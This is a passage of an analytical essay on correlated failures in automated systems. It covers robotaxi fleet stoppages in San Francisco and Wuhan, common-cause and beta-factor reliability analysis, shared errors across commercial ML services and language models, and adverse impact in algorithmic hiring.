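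The queue also outlasts the surge. If requests fall back to 20 a minute after the first ten minutes, the staff shrink the backlog by only 20 a minute and need another half an hour to clear it. In San Francisco, most of the reports to the city came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. A slowly shrinking backlog would explain this, but so would cars meeting more dark signals on the way to their depots, and Waymo has not published the length of its queue. Since a waiting car doesn't usually send a second request, the backlog for a fleet of 829 cars could hardly have passed 829, at which point every car would have been stopped.

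The order in which staff answer the cars' requests matters too. Before Waymo gave its explanation, Bryant Walker Smith, a law scholar who specialises in automated driving, suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for ranking and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He also noticed in pictures of the jams that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might then have to free one particular car first, which is difficult if the software treats each car as independent.

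When one car reaches a broken traffic signal, having a person check the situation is a sensible precaution that takes a few seconds. Waymo says it introduced these checks out of caution when it had few cars, and that they worked in smaller outages. That experience was a poor guide to a large outage. During the blackout, many cars requested checks at the same moment, which delayed the answers.

### What is known about Wuhan

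Police in Wuhan began receiving reports of Apollo Go cars blocking the roads at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Early the next morning, they announced that nobody had been hurt and that a system failure was the suspected cause. They said that several cars were involved but gave no exact number.

Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, attributes the figure of at least 100 to unnamed media reports. Another press article, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives 80 to 100. One passenger told Wang that his car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road and that a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Calls to customer service went unanswered, and after half an hour a recorded message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". Videos online appeared to show other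 vehicles running into the back of stopped robotaxis.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central systems than suffered a fault in their driving software. 数智研究社 presents the lost connection as the established cause without giving evidence, and says each car then followed a "minimal risk" procedure and stopped where it was. A city transport official said on 2 April that the authorities would publish the results of their investigation. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause, and no official finding appears to be public.

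If the press accounts are right, the same lost connection that stopped the cars would also have cut them off from remote help. Zhu thought the cars should have pulled over. Engineers call the stable state that an automated car should reach when it can't continue its trip a *minimal risk condition*. Smith has argued for years that the industry's definition needs a minimum standard, so that stopping in a live traffic lane would not automatically qualify.

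### The response of regulators

China's national government acted within two weeks. On 14 April three ministries told local authorities to inspect their road tests of automated vehicles and correct any problems (CGTN's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles*, 2026). Reuters' *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (2026) connected the order with Wuhan. Later that month the government suspended new permits, which stopped companies from enlarging their fleets or starting new tests (Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage*, 2026). The suspension had ended by late July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026). Apollo Go returned to three outlying districts of Wuhan in early August.

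A draft national standard, completed in June, addresses the suspected fault directly and would be mandatory. 王 (2026) explains in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* that companies may use remote assistance, but the car must not depend on it for driving. If the connection fails, the car must bring itself to a safe stop. Because this requirement applies to each car individually, a hundred cars could all meet it and still fill the hard shoulder of a ring road.

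California's rules deal more with emergency crews. Operators must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local officials can electronically order driverless cars out of an area (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Operators then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave (Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*). The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026)). They implement a state law that predates the blackout, but they fit the problems it caused well. A 53-minute call, most of it on hold, would now be a clear breach. The DMV can also restrict the size of an operator's fleet, as the trucking site CDLLife reported. However,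 answering the phone promptly won't get a car moved if the remote staff have 600 others to deal with.

San Francisco asked the California Public Utilities Commission to go further and require emergency plans, which operators would test in exercises with the city and expand as their fleets grow. Waymo argued that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's current rulemaking. The commission's September draft decision, *Track 1A Decision* (2026), covered matters such as airports and the reinstatement of permits but had no section on stoppages or emergency planning.

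### Common-cause analysis and the beta factor

Nuclear engineers have worked on this kind of problem for decades, because a reactor's safety often depends on two or three pumps that back one another up. In a *common-cause analysis*, they start with the parts counted as independent in the safety argument and look for anything those parts share, such as a power supply, a room, a maintenance crew or a version of the software. They work out which events could disable several parts through that shared element, then either remove the link, for example by putting the pumps in separate rooms, or add the shared failure to their calculations.

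The simplest way to add it is the *beta-factor model*, which the American engineer Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s. It divides the failures of each unit into a fraction *β* that disables every unit at once and a remainder that affects one unit alone. If each unit fails with probability *Q* when it has to work, two units fail together with probability

*βQ* + [(1 − *β*)*Q*]².

If two units each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. If 5% of each unit's failures are shared, then in a million demands both units fail about 50 times from shared failures and about 0.9 times from independent ones. A joint failure is then about 50 times as likely as it would be if all failures were independent.

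| Units that must all fail | Failures independent | 5% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 19,600 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

When some failures are shared, a third unit adds almost nothing, because a shared failure disables all three. Improving each unit also helps less, since halving *Q* divides the probability that two units both fail by four if their failures are independent, but only by about two if some are shared.

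A Waymo car relies on a remote human assistant as a backup when its software is unsure. If the software needs help at one junction in 1,000, and one reply in 1,000 comes late, multiplying the two rates gives one long wait per million junctions. This calculation is correct when the two faults are unrelated, but it fails in a blackout, which causes both the requests for help and the late replies.

In this model, *β* is nearly equal to *ρ*, the correlation between two cars' stalls, when failures are rare. In a fleet of 1,000, a correlation of 5% would make the variance of the daily number of stalls about 51 times what it would be if the cars failed independently. However, the assumption that a shared event disables every unit is too crude for most fleets. During the San Francisco blackout, for example, the cars still crossed thousands of intersections with dark signals. More elaborate versions,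 such as the alpha-factor model, give separate probabilities to events that disable two units, three units and so on.

### Why beta is hard to estimate for new software

Engineers can estimate *β* by counting failures if they have a long record. If a type of pump has failed 200 times and 10 of those failures also disabled its twin, the estimate is 5%, and the true value is probably between about 2% and 9%. The nuclear industry pools records from many plants to get even this much data. When there are few records, engineers score a design on a checklist that covers factors such as physical separation, differences between the units and staff training. IEC 61508, a general international standard for electronic safety systems, has a checklist like this that mostly gives values between 0.5% and 10%, but it applies to hardware faults.

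Software has no comparable record. Fleet-wide stoppages are rare, and even after 1,000 days without one, an operator can be only 95% confident that they happen no more than once every 333 days on average. Each update also changes the product, so a year without stoppages may be weak evidence about the next year's software.

Estimating *β* is harder still because it depends on events outside the car as much as on the software. Identical programs tend to react the same way to the same input. When one traffic signal loses power, cars reach it one at a time and their failures look independent, but when 500 lose power, every car in the area faces the same problem. The shared fraction of failures then rises from near zero to a much higher value, even though the software hasn't changed. To estimate that fraction, an analyst has to know how often blackouts, network failures and earthquakes happen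 and how large they are, which a log of past car faults won't contain.

Running two different driving systems in the same fleet would make its cars less likely to fail together, but only to the extent that the systems fail in different situations.

### Testing a whole fleet

An assessor who can't estimate the shared fraction can still test what happens when a shared failure occurs. Smith and the legal scholar Matt Wansley have called for emergency planning for lost communications and for overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews. The car-by-car tests in a typical safety case would miss most of these problems.

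To test for a loss of network, the operator could disconnect a few cars on a closed track and the rest in simulation, then record where each one stops and whether it blocks a lane. The same test should include a power outage, because Waymo's new method for power outages is to mark the affected region and inform the cars, and a disconnected car would never receive that message.

To test how an operator handles mass requests for help, a simulator could turn off every traffic signal in a district at rush hour and send the resulting requests to the real assistance software and staff. The useful measurements are the longest wait, the largest number of cars in traffic lanes at one time, and the time the streets take to clear. An operator should run the test at both its current and its planned fleet size. The pass mark could be a safety constraint, for instance that no more than 20 cars ever block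 lanes for over two minutes. This would treat the stoppages during the outage as one pattern of losses, as Koopman and Widen's definition of risk allows.

A staged rollout, in which the operator installs new software on a few cars first, can catch a faulty update. Suppose an update makes each car stall on one day in 100, which would mean ten stalls a day in a fleet of 1,000. If ten cars run the update for a week, there is about an even chance that at least one will stall. If 100 cars then run it for another week, at least one stall is almost certain, and the operator can withdraw the update before most cars have it. But the early stages will miss a fault that appears only when the whole fleet needs help at once, because so few cars will never produce a queue of 600 requests.

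Koopman and Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who has advised the US road-safety regulator, want extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size, according to Reuters' *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025). That size would have to depend on the city, because fifty stalled cars would be a nuisance on a wide grid of streets but might close the only road to a hospital elsewhere.

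### What shared software makes easier

Shared software also lets an operator repair every car with one fix, faster than anyone could retrain all the human drivers in a city. Waymo has added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. Its product director, Chinmay Jain, told the March hearing that in a regional outage the company can now message the fleet so that the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In the queue example, this reduces the number of requests, which is the right remedy because it works for a fleet of any size.

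This is an advantage because it makes a repeat of the same failure less likely, but it depends on the operator finding the right cause. In Wuhan, the public cannot check whether Baidu has. The fix also has a drawback, because Waymo introduced the confirmation checks to stop cars from entering a junction wrongly, and without them more cars will cross on the software's judgement alone.

A defender of robotaxis can also point out that police reported no injuries in Wuhan. A car that stops when it loses contact is usually safer for its passengers than one that keeps driving, and a shared fault in the steering or brakes could have been far worse. Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026) reports that Li, Baidu's founder, said in November 2026 that Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times better than that of human drivers. The Wuhan stoppage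 would barely affect such a figure. By mid-2026 the cars had driven more than 240 million kilometres with nobody at the wheel, so a hundred stalls add only one for every 2.4 million kilometres.

Nobody was injured that evening, but that is limited evidence about the next stoppage, which might coincide with an earthquake or a large fire. The stoppage in Wuhan also affected people who were nowhere near it. With the cause unknown, Apollo Go withdrew every car in the city for four months, and passengers who had paid 4 to 16 yuan for a ten-kilometre ride went back to taxis at 18 to 30 yuan.

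## Commercial AI services that fail the same people

The robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan failed together because each fleet depended on one company's software and staff. Failures can also coincide when systems come from different companies. If a bank's telephone service can't recognize what a customer says, she can move to a bank that uses another company's speech recognition, but this helps only if it works for her.

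Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, measured how often the alternatives also fail when one service does. They studied nine commercial services from Amazon, Baidu, Face++, Google, IBM and Microsoft, three each for recognising spoken commands, naming the emotion on a face, and judging whether a review is positive or negative. Other researchers had run the services on the same public test sets every year from 2020 to 2022, and Toups and colleagues analysed the results for eleven of these sets. The error rates are now historical, since the companies have had years to change their products, but the method works for any group of systems that a person might try in turn.

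### The failure matrix

The method starts with a *failure matrix*, a table with one row for each person or test case and one column for each system. A cell contains 1 if the system got that case wrong and 0 if it got it right. Each column's average is that system's error rate, which is what developers usually report. Each row shows what would happen to one person who tried every system. If a row is all 1s, every available system got that person wrong, which is called a *systemic failure*.

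Toups and colleagues give the example of three employers and ten excellent candidates, where each employer wrongly rejects two. If all three reject the same two people, those two get no offers. If the three pairs don't overlap, everyone gets at least two offers. Each employer's error rate is 20% in both cases.

Some systemic failures will occur by chance, so Toups and colleagues compare the observed number with an *independence baseline*, the rate of joint failure expected if each system failed independently at its own observed rate. For *k* systems with error rates *f*₁ to *f*ₖ, the expected rate of systemic failure is the product *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ. The baseline also predicts how many cases should defeat one system, two systems and so on. These numbers follow the *Poisson-binomial distribution*, which describes the number of heads from a set of coins that are each biased differently.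 To find the probability of exactly *t* failures, take every possible group *A* of *t* systems, multiply the error rates of the systems in the group by the success rates of the others, and add up the results:

P(*t* failures) = Σ over groups *A* of size *t* of [ ∏ *f*ⱼ for *j* in *A* × ∏ (1 − *f*ⱼ) for *j* not in *A* ].

One of the test sets, DIGIT, has 2,000 recordings of people saying single digits. Microsoft's service got 21.7% of them wrong, IBM's 25.9% and Google's 47.2%. If the errors were independent, all three services would fail together on 2.7% of the recordings (the product of the three rates), or about 53. They actually failed together on 12.9%, or about 258. All three were also correct together more often than independence would predict, and Toups and colleagues found both patterns in all eleven test sets.

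When Microsoft's service, the most accurate of the three, got a DIGIT recording wrong, the other two both failed 59% of the time, compared with the 12% expected if the services failed independently. When Google's service failed, the other two both failed 27% of the time.

### Comparing groups of systems

Inaccurate systems will fail together more often than accurate ones even if their errors are unrelated. To allow for this, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, had proposed dividing the observed rate of systemic failure by the expected rate:

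*H* = observed rate of systemic failure ÷ (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ).

The table shows this ratio, calculated from the published error rates, for five of the eleven test sets. A value of 1 means joint failures are as common as chance predicts, and DIGIT has a value of 4.9.

| Test set | Lowest error rate | All fail, expected | All fail, observed | Ratio *H* | Share of the best service's errors that all three made |
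|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT (spoken digits) | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 4.9 | 59% |
| FLUENT (spoken commands) | 1.9% | 0.004% | 1.0% | about 260 | 53% |
| AFNET (faces) | 27.7% | 3.2% | 17.8% | 5.6 | 64% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 13.6% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3.0 | 32% |
| WAIMAI (takeaway reviews) | 11.0% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 | 59% |

The ratio for FLUENT is more than fifty times the ratio for DIGIT, although in both sets the other services repeated slightly more than half of the best service's errors. The ratios differ so much because all three services can't fail together more often than the best one fails, which limits the ratio to about 8 for DIGIT and nearly 500 for FLUENT. A very large ratio can therefore occur even when systemic failure is rare, so an analyst who reports the ratio should also give the rate of systemic failure.

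The rows in these test sets are also recordings, pictures and reviews rather than people. A handful of speakers made the DIGIT recordings, each saying every digit many times. A systemic failure rate of 12.9% could mean that the services hardly ever understood one of the speakers, who would be shut out. It could also mean that they occasionally misheard everyone, in which case people would mostly just have to repeat a digit.

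### Who benefits when a service improves

Toups and colleagues also looked at every case in which a service's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point from one year to the next. On average, 27% of the errors the service could have corrected were ones that both its rivals also made. Only about 10% of the errors it did correct were of this kind.

Amazon's service, for example, cut its error rate on the WAIMAI reviews by 2.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2021. It corrected its errors on 78 reviews that both rivals got wrong, but made new errors on 78 others that both rivals got wrong, so the number of systemic failures did not fall. Nearly two-thirds of its corrections were on reviews that both rivals already judged correctly.

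Such a correction helps anyone who can't switch, such as a customer whose only bank uses the improved service, but it does nothing for people whom every service fails. Toups and colleagues point out that a company often can't see its rivals' failures, and that nobody is responsible for reducing the failures they share. Developers may also have corrected the easiest errors first, which would produce the same pattern without any neglect.

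### Skin lesions, models and doctors

Toups and colleagues used the same method to compare two models, ModelDerm and DeepDerm, with two board-certified dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions. Biopsies had established which lesions were malignant. Both pairs failed together more often than the baseline predicted. The excess was larger for the dermatologists, so their opinions were far from independent of each other.

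The models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than the baseline on the darkest skin and 1.5 points less often on the lightest. The doctors showed no significant difference between skin tones, although their outcomes were more alike than the models' in every group.

With around 200 photographs in each group, the result for two independent models would seldom differ from the baseline by more than about 3.5 points. The 8.2-point difference is therefore unlikely to be chance, but the 1.5-point difference could easily be. Both models and doctors performed worst on dark skin, which may explain part of the gap, because a higher error rate leaves more room for joint failures. Two models and two doctors are also too few to support a conclusion about dermatology in general.

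### Language models that make the same mistakes

Large language models now do many of the tasks that once needed separate services. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on HELM, a leaderboard from Stanford University, and 349 on another run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each HELM question has three wrong options, so models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with the 13% expected from random choice.

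Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, although neither company had announced any connection. Shared mistakes also distort grading by AI. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others, it overrated models weaker than itself because it counted an answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

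Taking the most common answer from several models is a poor way to catch errors if the models err together. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini alone was right on 90.5%. If each model had kept its own error rate but erred independently of the others, a simple majority would have been right about 98% of the time. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

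Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is a little too strong. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored nearly ten points more than the average one, so it would help someone who didn't know which model was best. Their inference that the group "knows" the answer is also weak. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 people guessing at random among four options would include at least one correct guess 98.7% of the time.

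The loss from correlation can be expressed as a number of independent votes. If *n* models have an average correlation *ρ* between their errors, they are worth about

*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. The bracket is the same factor that increased the variance of the stalled taxis. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models used as judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 in total, where independence predicts fewer than one.

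*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tests the newest models in any of these studies. Its 67 models include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok-4.3. All 67 got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, or 5.2%, while a calculation from how often each pair of models failed together predicted only 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and because software marked the answers, a mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure of every model.

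Chen proves that correlations between pairs of systems do not determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three systems each fail on half of all cases. In one arrangement, all three fail on a quarter of the cases, and exactly one fails on each of the others. In another, none fail on a quarter of the cases, and exactly two fail on each of the others. In both arrangements, any two systems fail together on a quarter of the cases, just as independent systems would. Yet 25% of people have no working system in the first arrangement, while everyone has at least one in the second. An audit therefore needs the full failure matrix.

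Correlations can also arise from the way a researcher defines an error. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro describes the three models as effectively a single oracle.

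However, two forecasters' errors can be correlated even if their forecasts are unrelated, because both errors are measured against the same outcome. Suppose 30% of the events happen, and two forecasters ignore the questions and independently pick random numbers around 30%. Both will be about 70 points too low whenever an event happens and about 30 points too high whenever it doesn't. If their picks typically vary by ten points, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.95. All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault.

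### Whether some cases are simply harder

The independence baseline has a similar weakness, because systems with nothing in common will still fail together more often than it predicts if some cases are harder than others. Suppose a fifth of all cases are hard, and two unrelated systems each fail on half of the hard cases and none of the easy ones. Each has an error rate of 10%, so the baseline predicts joint failure on 1% of cases, but the systems will fail together on 5%.

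Toups and colleagues knew this when they chose independence as their baseline. They argue that hardness depends on the observer, since a picture that is easy for a person may be hard for a model, and that correcting for it would mean adopting one group's idea of what is hard. They also argue that being failed by every service does the same harm whatever the cause. They are right about the harm, but the remedy depends on the cause. If three speech services fail because they lack training data for an accent, their developers can collect more, whereas a speaker whose recording is mostly static needs a better telephone line.

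They also tested whether the joint failures could be explained by images that people find hard too. Ten people had labelled each picture in one set of faces, and the services failed together more often than the baseline even on pictures where all ten agreed. But on the 356 skin photographs that both dermatologists judged correctly, the two models failed together at almost exactly the baseline rate. The excess joint failures came from photographs that at least one dermatologist got wrong, which supports the objection, at least for this small set.

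Their alternative baseline treats a fraction *α* of cases as hard and multiplies every system's error rate on those cases by 1 + Δ. On the easy cases it multiplies the rate by 1 − *α*Δ/(1 − *α*), which keeps each system's overall error rate unchanged. It assumes that failures are independent within each kind of case. For most test sets, the best fit made 20% to 30% of the cases hard, with error rates two to five times the average. Toups and colleagues call these values "quite extreme", but the values don't seem implausible, since many ordinary exams contain questions that candidates miss several times as often as the average question.

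This kind of difficulty can't fully explain the joint failures on DIGIT. Google's service failed on 47.2% of the recordings, so difficulty can multiply its error rate by at most 2.12, which brings it to 100%. With that limit, the three services could fail together on at most 2.65% × 2.12², or 11.9%, of the recordings, slightly less than the 12.9% observed. Another kind of difficulty would match the observed rate: if every service failed on the same 12.3% or so of the recordings and the remaining errors were independent, all three would fail on 12.9%. Whether those 250 or so recordings are unintelligible or the services share a weakness can't be determined from the matrix without listening to the recordings.

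Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested the objection on language models, using the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues. (Nikhil Garg worked on both studies.) They borrowed a method from educational testing called *item response theory*, in which the probability that model *j* answers question *i* correctly is

Φ(*a*ᵢ*θ*ⱼ + *d*ᵢ).

Here *θ*ⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ is how easy the question is, *a*ᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the total into a probability. Jo and colleagues estimated these values, subtracted the predicted results from the actual ones, and looked for correlation between models in the differences. The models looked strongly correlated when they gave every question the same difficulty, but most of the correlation disappeared when they let difficulty vary, and for some pairs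 of models it became slightly negative.

This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the estimates of difficulty come from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions that expose it just look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by analysing OpenAI's models alone, which should be closely related. The models appeared uncorrelated until they added other companies' models to the analysis. Jo and colleagues also prove that a baseline with enough hidden traits can explain away any correlation. They could not tell whether the HELM models were independent or the baseline was hiding their correlation. On the more varied Hugging Face leaderboard, they concluded that some real correlation remained, because the models clustered by developer and model family rather than by their strengths in different subjects.

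Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores differences in difficulty and treats all wrong answers as equally tempting. If three-quarters of wrong answers go to one option and the rest split evenly between two others, unrelated test-takers will agree 59% of the time when both are wrong, almost exactly the 60% observed on HELM. Two recent papers propose better baselines. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) shuffles each model's wrong answers among the questions, which accounts for habits such as favouring the first option. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the other models in the study to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers are. This accounts for trick questions, but it would also hide mistakes that all the models had learned from similar training data.

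Reading the failed cases can settle some of these doubts. In the Colombian test, all 15 models missed five questions, and Manrique and colleagues looked for the reasons. One question was about a government resolution that the models hadn't received, one was ambiguous, and one was about a point on which legal scholars disagree. Only the other two look like a weakness that the models share. Their correct answers were "both" and "none", and the models tended to choose more specific options.

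Finding out why systems fail the same people requires an experiment. Bommasani and colleagues trained small models to predict different facts about the same people, such as whether they had a job and whether they had health insurance. Some groups of models learned from the same records, and others learned from separate samples of the same data. Both kinds of group had nearly identical error rates, but models trained on the same records usually failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples. Sharing a large pretrained model gave mixed results. In tests on photographs, models built on a shared pretrained model failed together less often than models trained from scratch, which Bommasani and colleagues had not expected. Toups and colleagues suspected that shared data or components explained some of the joint failures of the commercial services, but they couldn't test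 this because the companies disclose so little about how they build the services.

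## One vendor's hiring algorithms and four million applications

Unlike the makers of those commercial services, the hiring-software company pymetrics gave outside researchers its records. It built online games for job applicants and sold employers recommendations based on the results. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) used the records in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* to examine whether the recommendations were unequal between racial groups and whether the same people were turned down repeatedly.

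*Algorithmic monoculture* occurs when many decision-makers use the same or similar algorithms. This can happen in hiring because employers buy their software from a few vendors. By May 2023, more than 60 of the 100 largest US companies were using algorithms from one vendor, HireVue.

### From games to recommendations

Applicants to pymetrics's clients played 12 or 16 short games, which measured traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed, trust and planning. For each role, pymetrics trained a model by contrasting the game results of at least 50 people already doing the job with random profiles from its own database. The model then gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended only those who scored above 0.5. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of applicants.

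Twelve of the games were the same for every position. pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them if that person applied for another position within 330 days, so one session of games could affect every application they made in that time.

The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Most of the jobs were white-collar, though about one application in eight was for manual work such as moving materials. Each position drew 2,404 applications on average, too many for recruiters to read them all, so Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection.

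The agreement between pymetrics and the researchers' university gave the company 30 days to review a paper before publication. The company could remove confidential information but could not change or veto the findings. If the findings were negative, it could start to fix the problem and have the paper record its efforts. These terms protected the researchers' independence but made their work hard to check, because the researchers could not share the data and had to delete it when their access ended on 31 December 2025. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and they want legislators to consider making access compulsory.

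### The four-fifths rule

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, has long used a rough test for unequal selection. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants who are selected, and its *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Under the *four-fifths rule*, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of *adverse impact*, unless the gap could plausibly be due to chance.

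To check for chance, Bommasani and colleagues used a standard test for the difference between two proportions:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)].

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate of the two groups combined. The gap counts as significant if *z* is at least 1.96.

Suppose a model recommends 120 of 200 White applicants (60%) and 18 of 40 Black applicants (45%). The impact ratio is 0.75, which is below four-fifths, but *z* is about 1.75, so the position does not show adverse impact. With twice as many applicants in each group and the same selection rates, *z* would be about 2.5 and the position would show adverse impact.

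When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications, no group came close to the limit. The models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a similar pooled analysis and found nothing that would prompt an investigation.

### How pooling hides a gap

The federal guidelines apply the rule to each job separately, and a pooled ratio can differ greatly from the ratios for the individual jobs. In this invented example, one vendor screens applicants for two jobs.

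| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 210 of 300 (70%) | 210 of 300 (70%) | 1.0 |
| Analyst job | 30 of 100 (30%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 0.6 |
| Both jobs pooled | 240 of 400 (60%) | 360 of 600 (60%) | 1.0 |

The analyst model fails the test, with a *z* of about 3.5. The pooled figures show no gap because three-quarters of the Black applicants applied for the job that accepts most people, compared with half of the White applicants. Pooling could also have pushed the ratio below 0.8 despite equal treatment in both jobs, if Black applicants had mostly applied for the more selective one.

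Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately, leaving out those where too few applicants had stated their race.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
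| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Black applicants submitted 39,986 applications to the 82 positions with adverse impact against them. Recommending these applicants at the same rate as the most selected group would have added 11,513 recommendations. That is about 29 more per 100 applications, far more than the pooled difference of six percentage points.

The 82 positions where the significance test found a gap were a tenth of the positions but received a quarter of Black applicants' applications. They averaged 488 applications from Black applicants, while the other tested positions averaged at most 166. The test detects a given gap more easily in a large sample, so it may have missed similar gaps in some positions with fewer applications, and the models for popular jobs weren't necessarily more biased.

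The gaps varied by type of work. After Bommasani and colleagues corrected for multiple tests, 8 of the 48 computing and mathematical positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants, compared with 2 of the 64 sales positions. Differences between men and women were rare, but when the researchers split applicants by both race and sex, 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. Using more and smaller groups probably accounts for part of this increase, because the highest selection rate among them tends to be higher by chance, which lowers every other group's ratio to it.

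These gaps appeared even though the games did not ask about race and pymetrics tried to remove such disparities from each model before using it. Outside researchers funded by the company had inspected seven models and confirmed that pymetrics trained them under a constraint against adverse impact. A model can satisfy such a constraint on its test sample and still produce a gap among later applicants who differ from that sample. It is unknown whether that happened here, since Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed its models.

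### Correcting for hundreds of tests

Because 772 significance tests will produce some false alarms, Bommasani and colleagues used the *Benjamini–Hochberg correction*, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results, here to 5%. The method starts from each test's *p*-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference. An analyst sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

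*p*-value in place *i* ≤ (*i* ÷ *m*) × 0.05.

That result and all those with smaller *p*-values count as significant. With 772 tests, the hundredth smallest *p*-value would have to be below about 0.0065, instead of the usual 0.05. Without the correction, 136 positions (17.6%) would have shown adverse impact on Black applicants, rather than 82. Bommasani and colleagues think the uncorrected figure may matter just as much for enforcement, because the EEOC may investigate a single employer and doesn't need to test hundreds of positions at once.

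Missing data is a more serious problem than false alarms. About 60% of applicants have no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make them undercount adverse impact, because they miss affected applicants and had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported their race. They are right about the number of people affected, but the ratios could be too high or too low if applicants who reported their race did better or worse than those who didn't. Some of the data is missing because some employers didn't let pymetrics ask about race. That wouldn't distort the ratio within a position, but it could make the tested positions unrepresentative.

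### Applicants turned down everywhere

Even if every position had passed the four-fifths rule, some applicants might still have been rejected from every position they applied for. This is *systemic rejection*, whether or not the rejections were justified. A single rejection meets this definition for anyone who applied only once, so Bommasani and colleagues looked at the roughly 534,000 people who applied for two or more positions.

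Of the 35,712 people who applied for four positions, 10% (about 3,600) received no recommendation. Of the 522 who applied for exactly ten, 4% (about 21) received none. The 4% figure is less reliable because the group is so much smaller, and the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5% to 6%.

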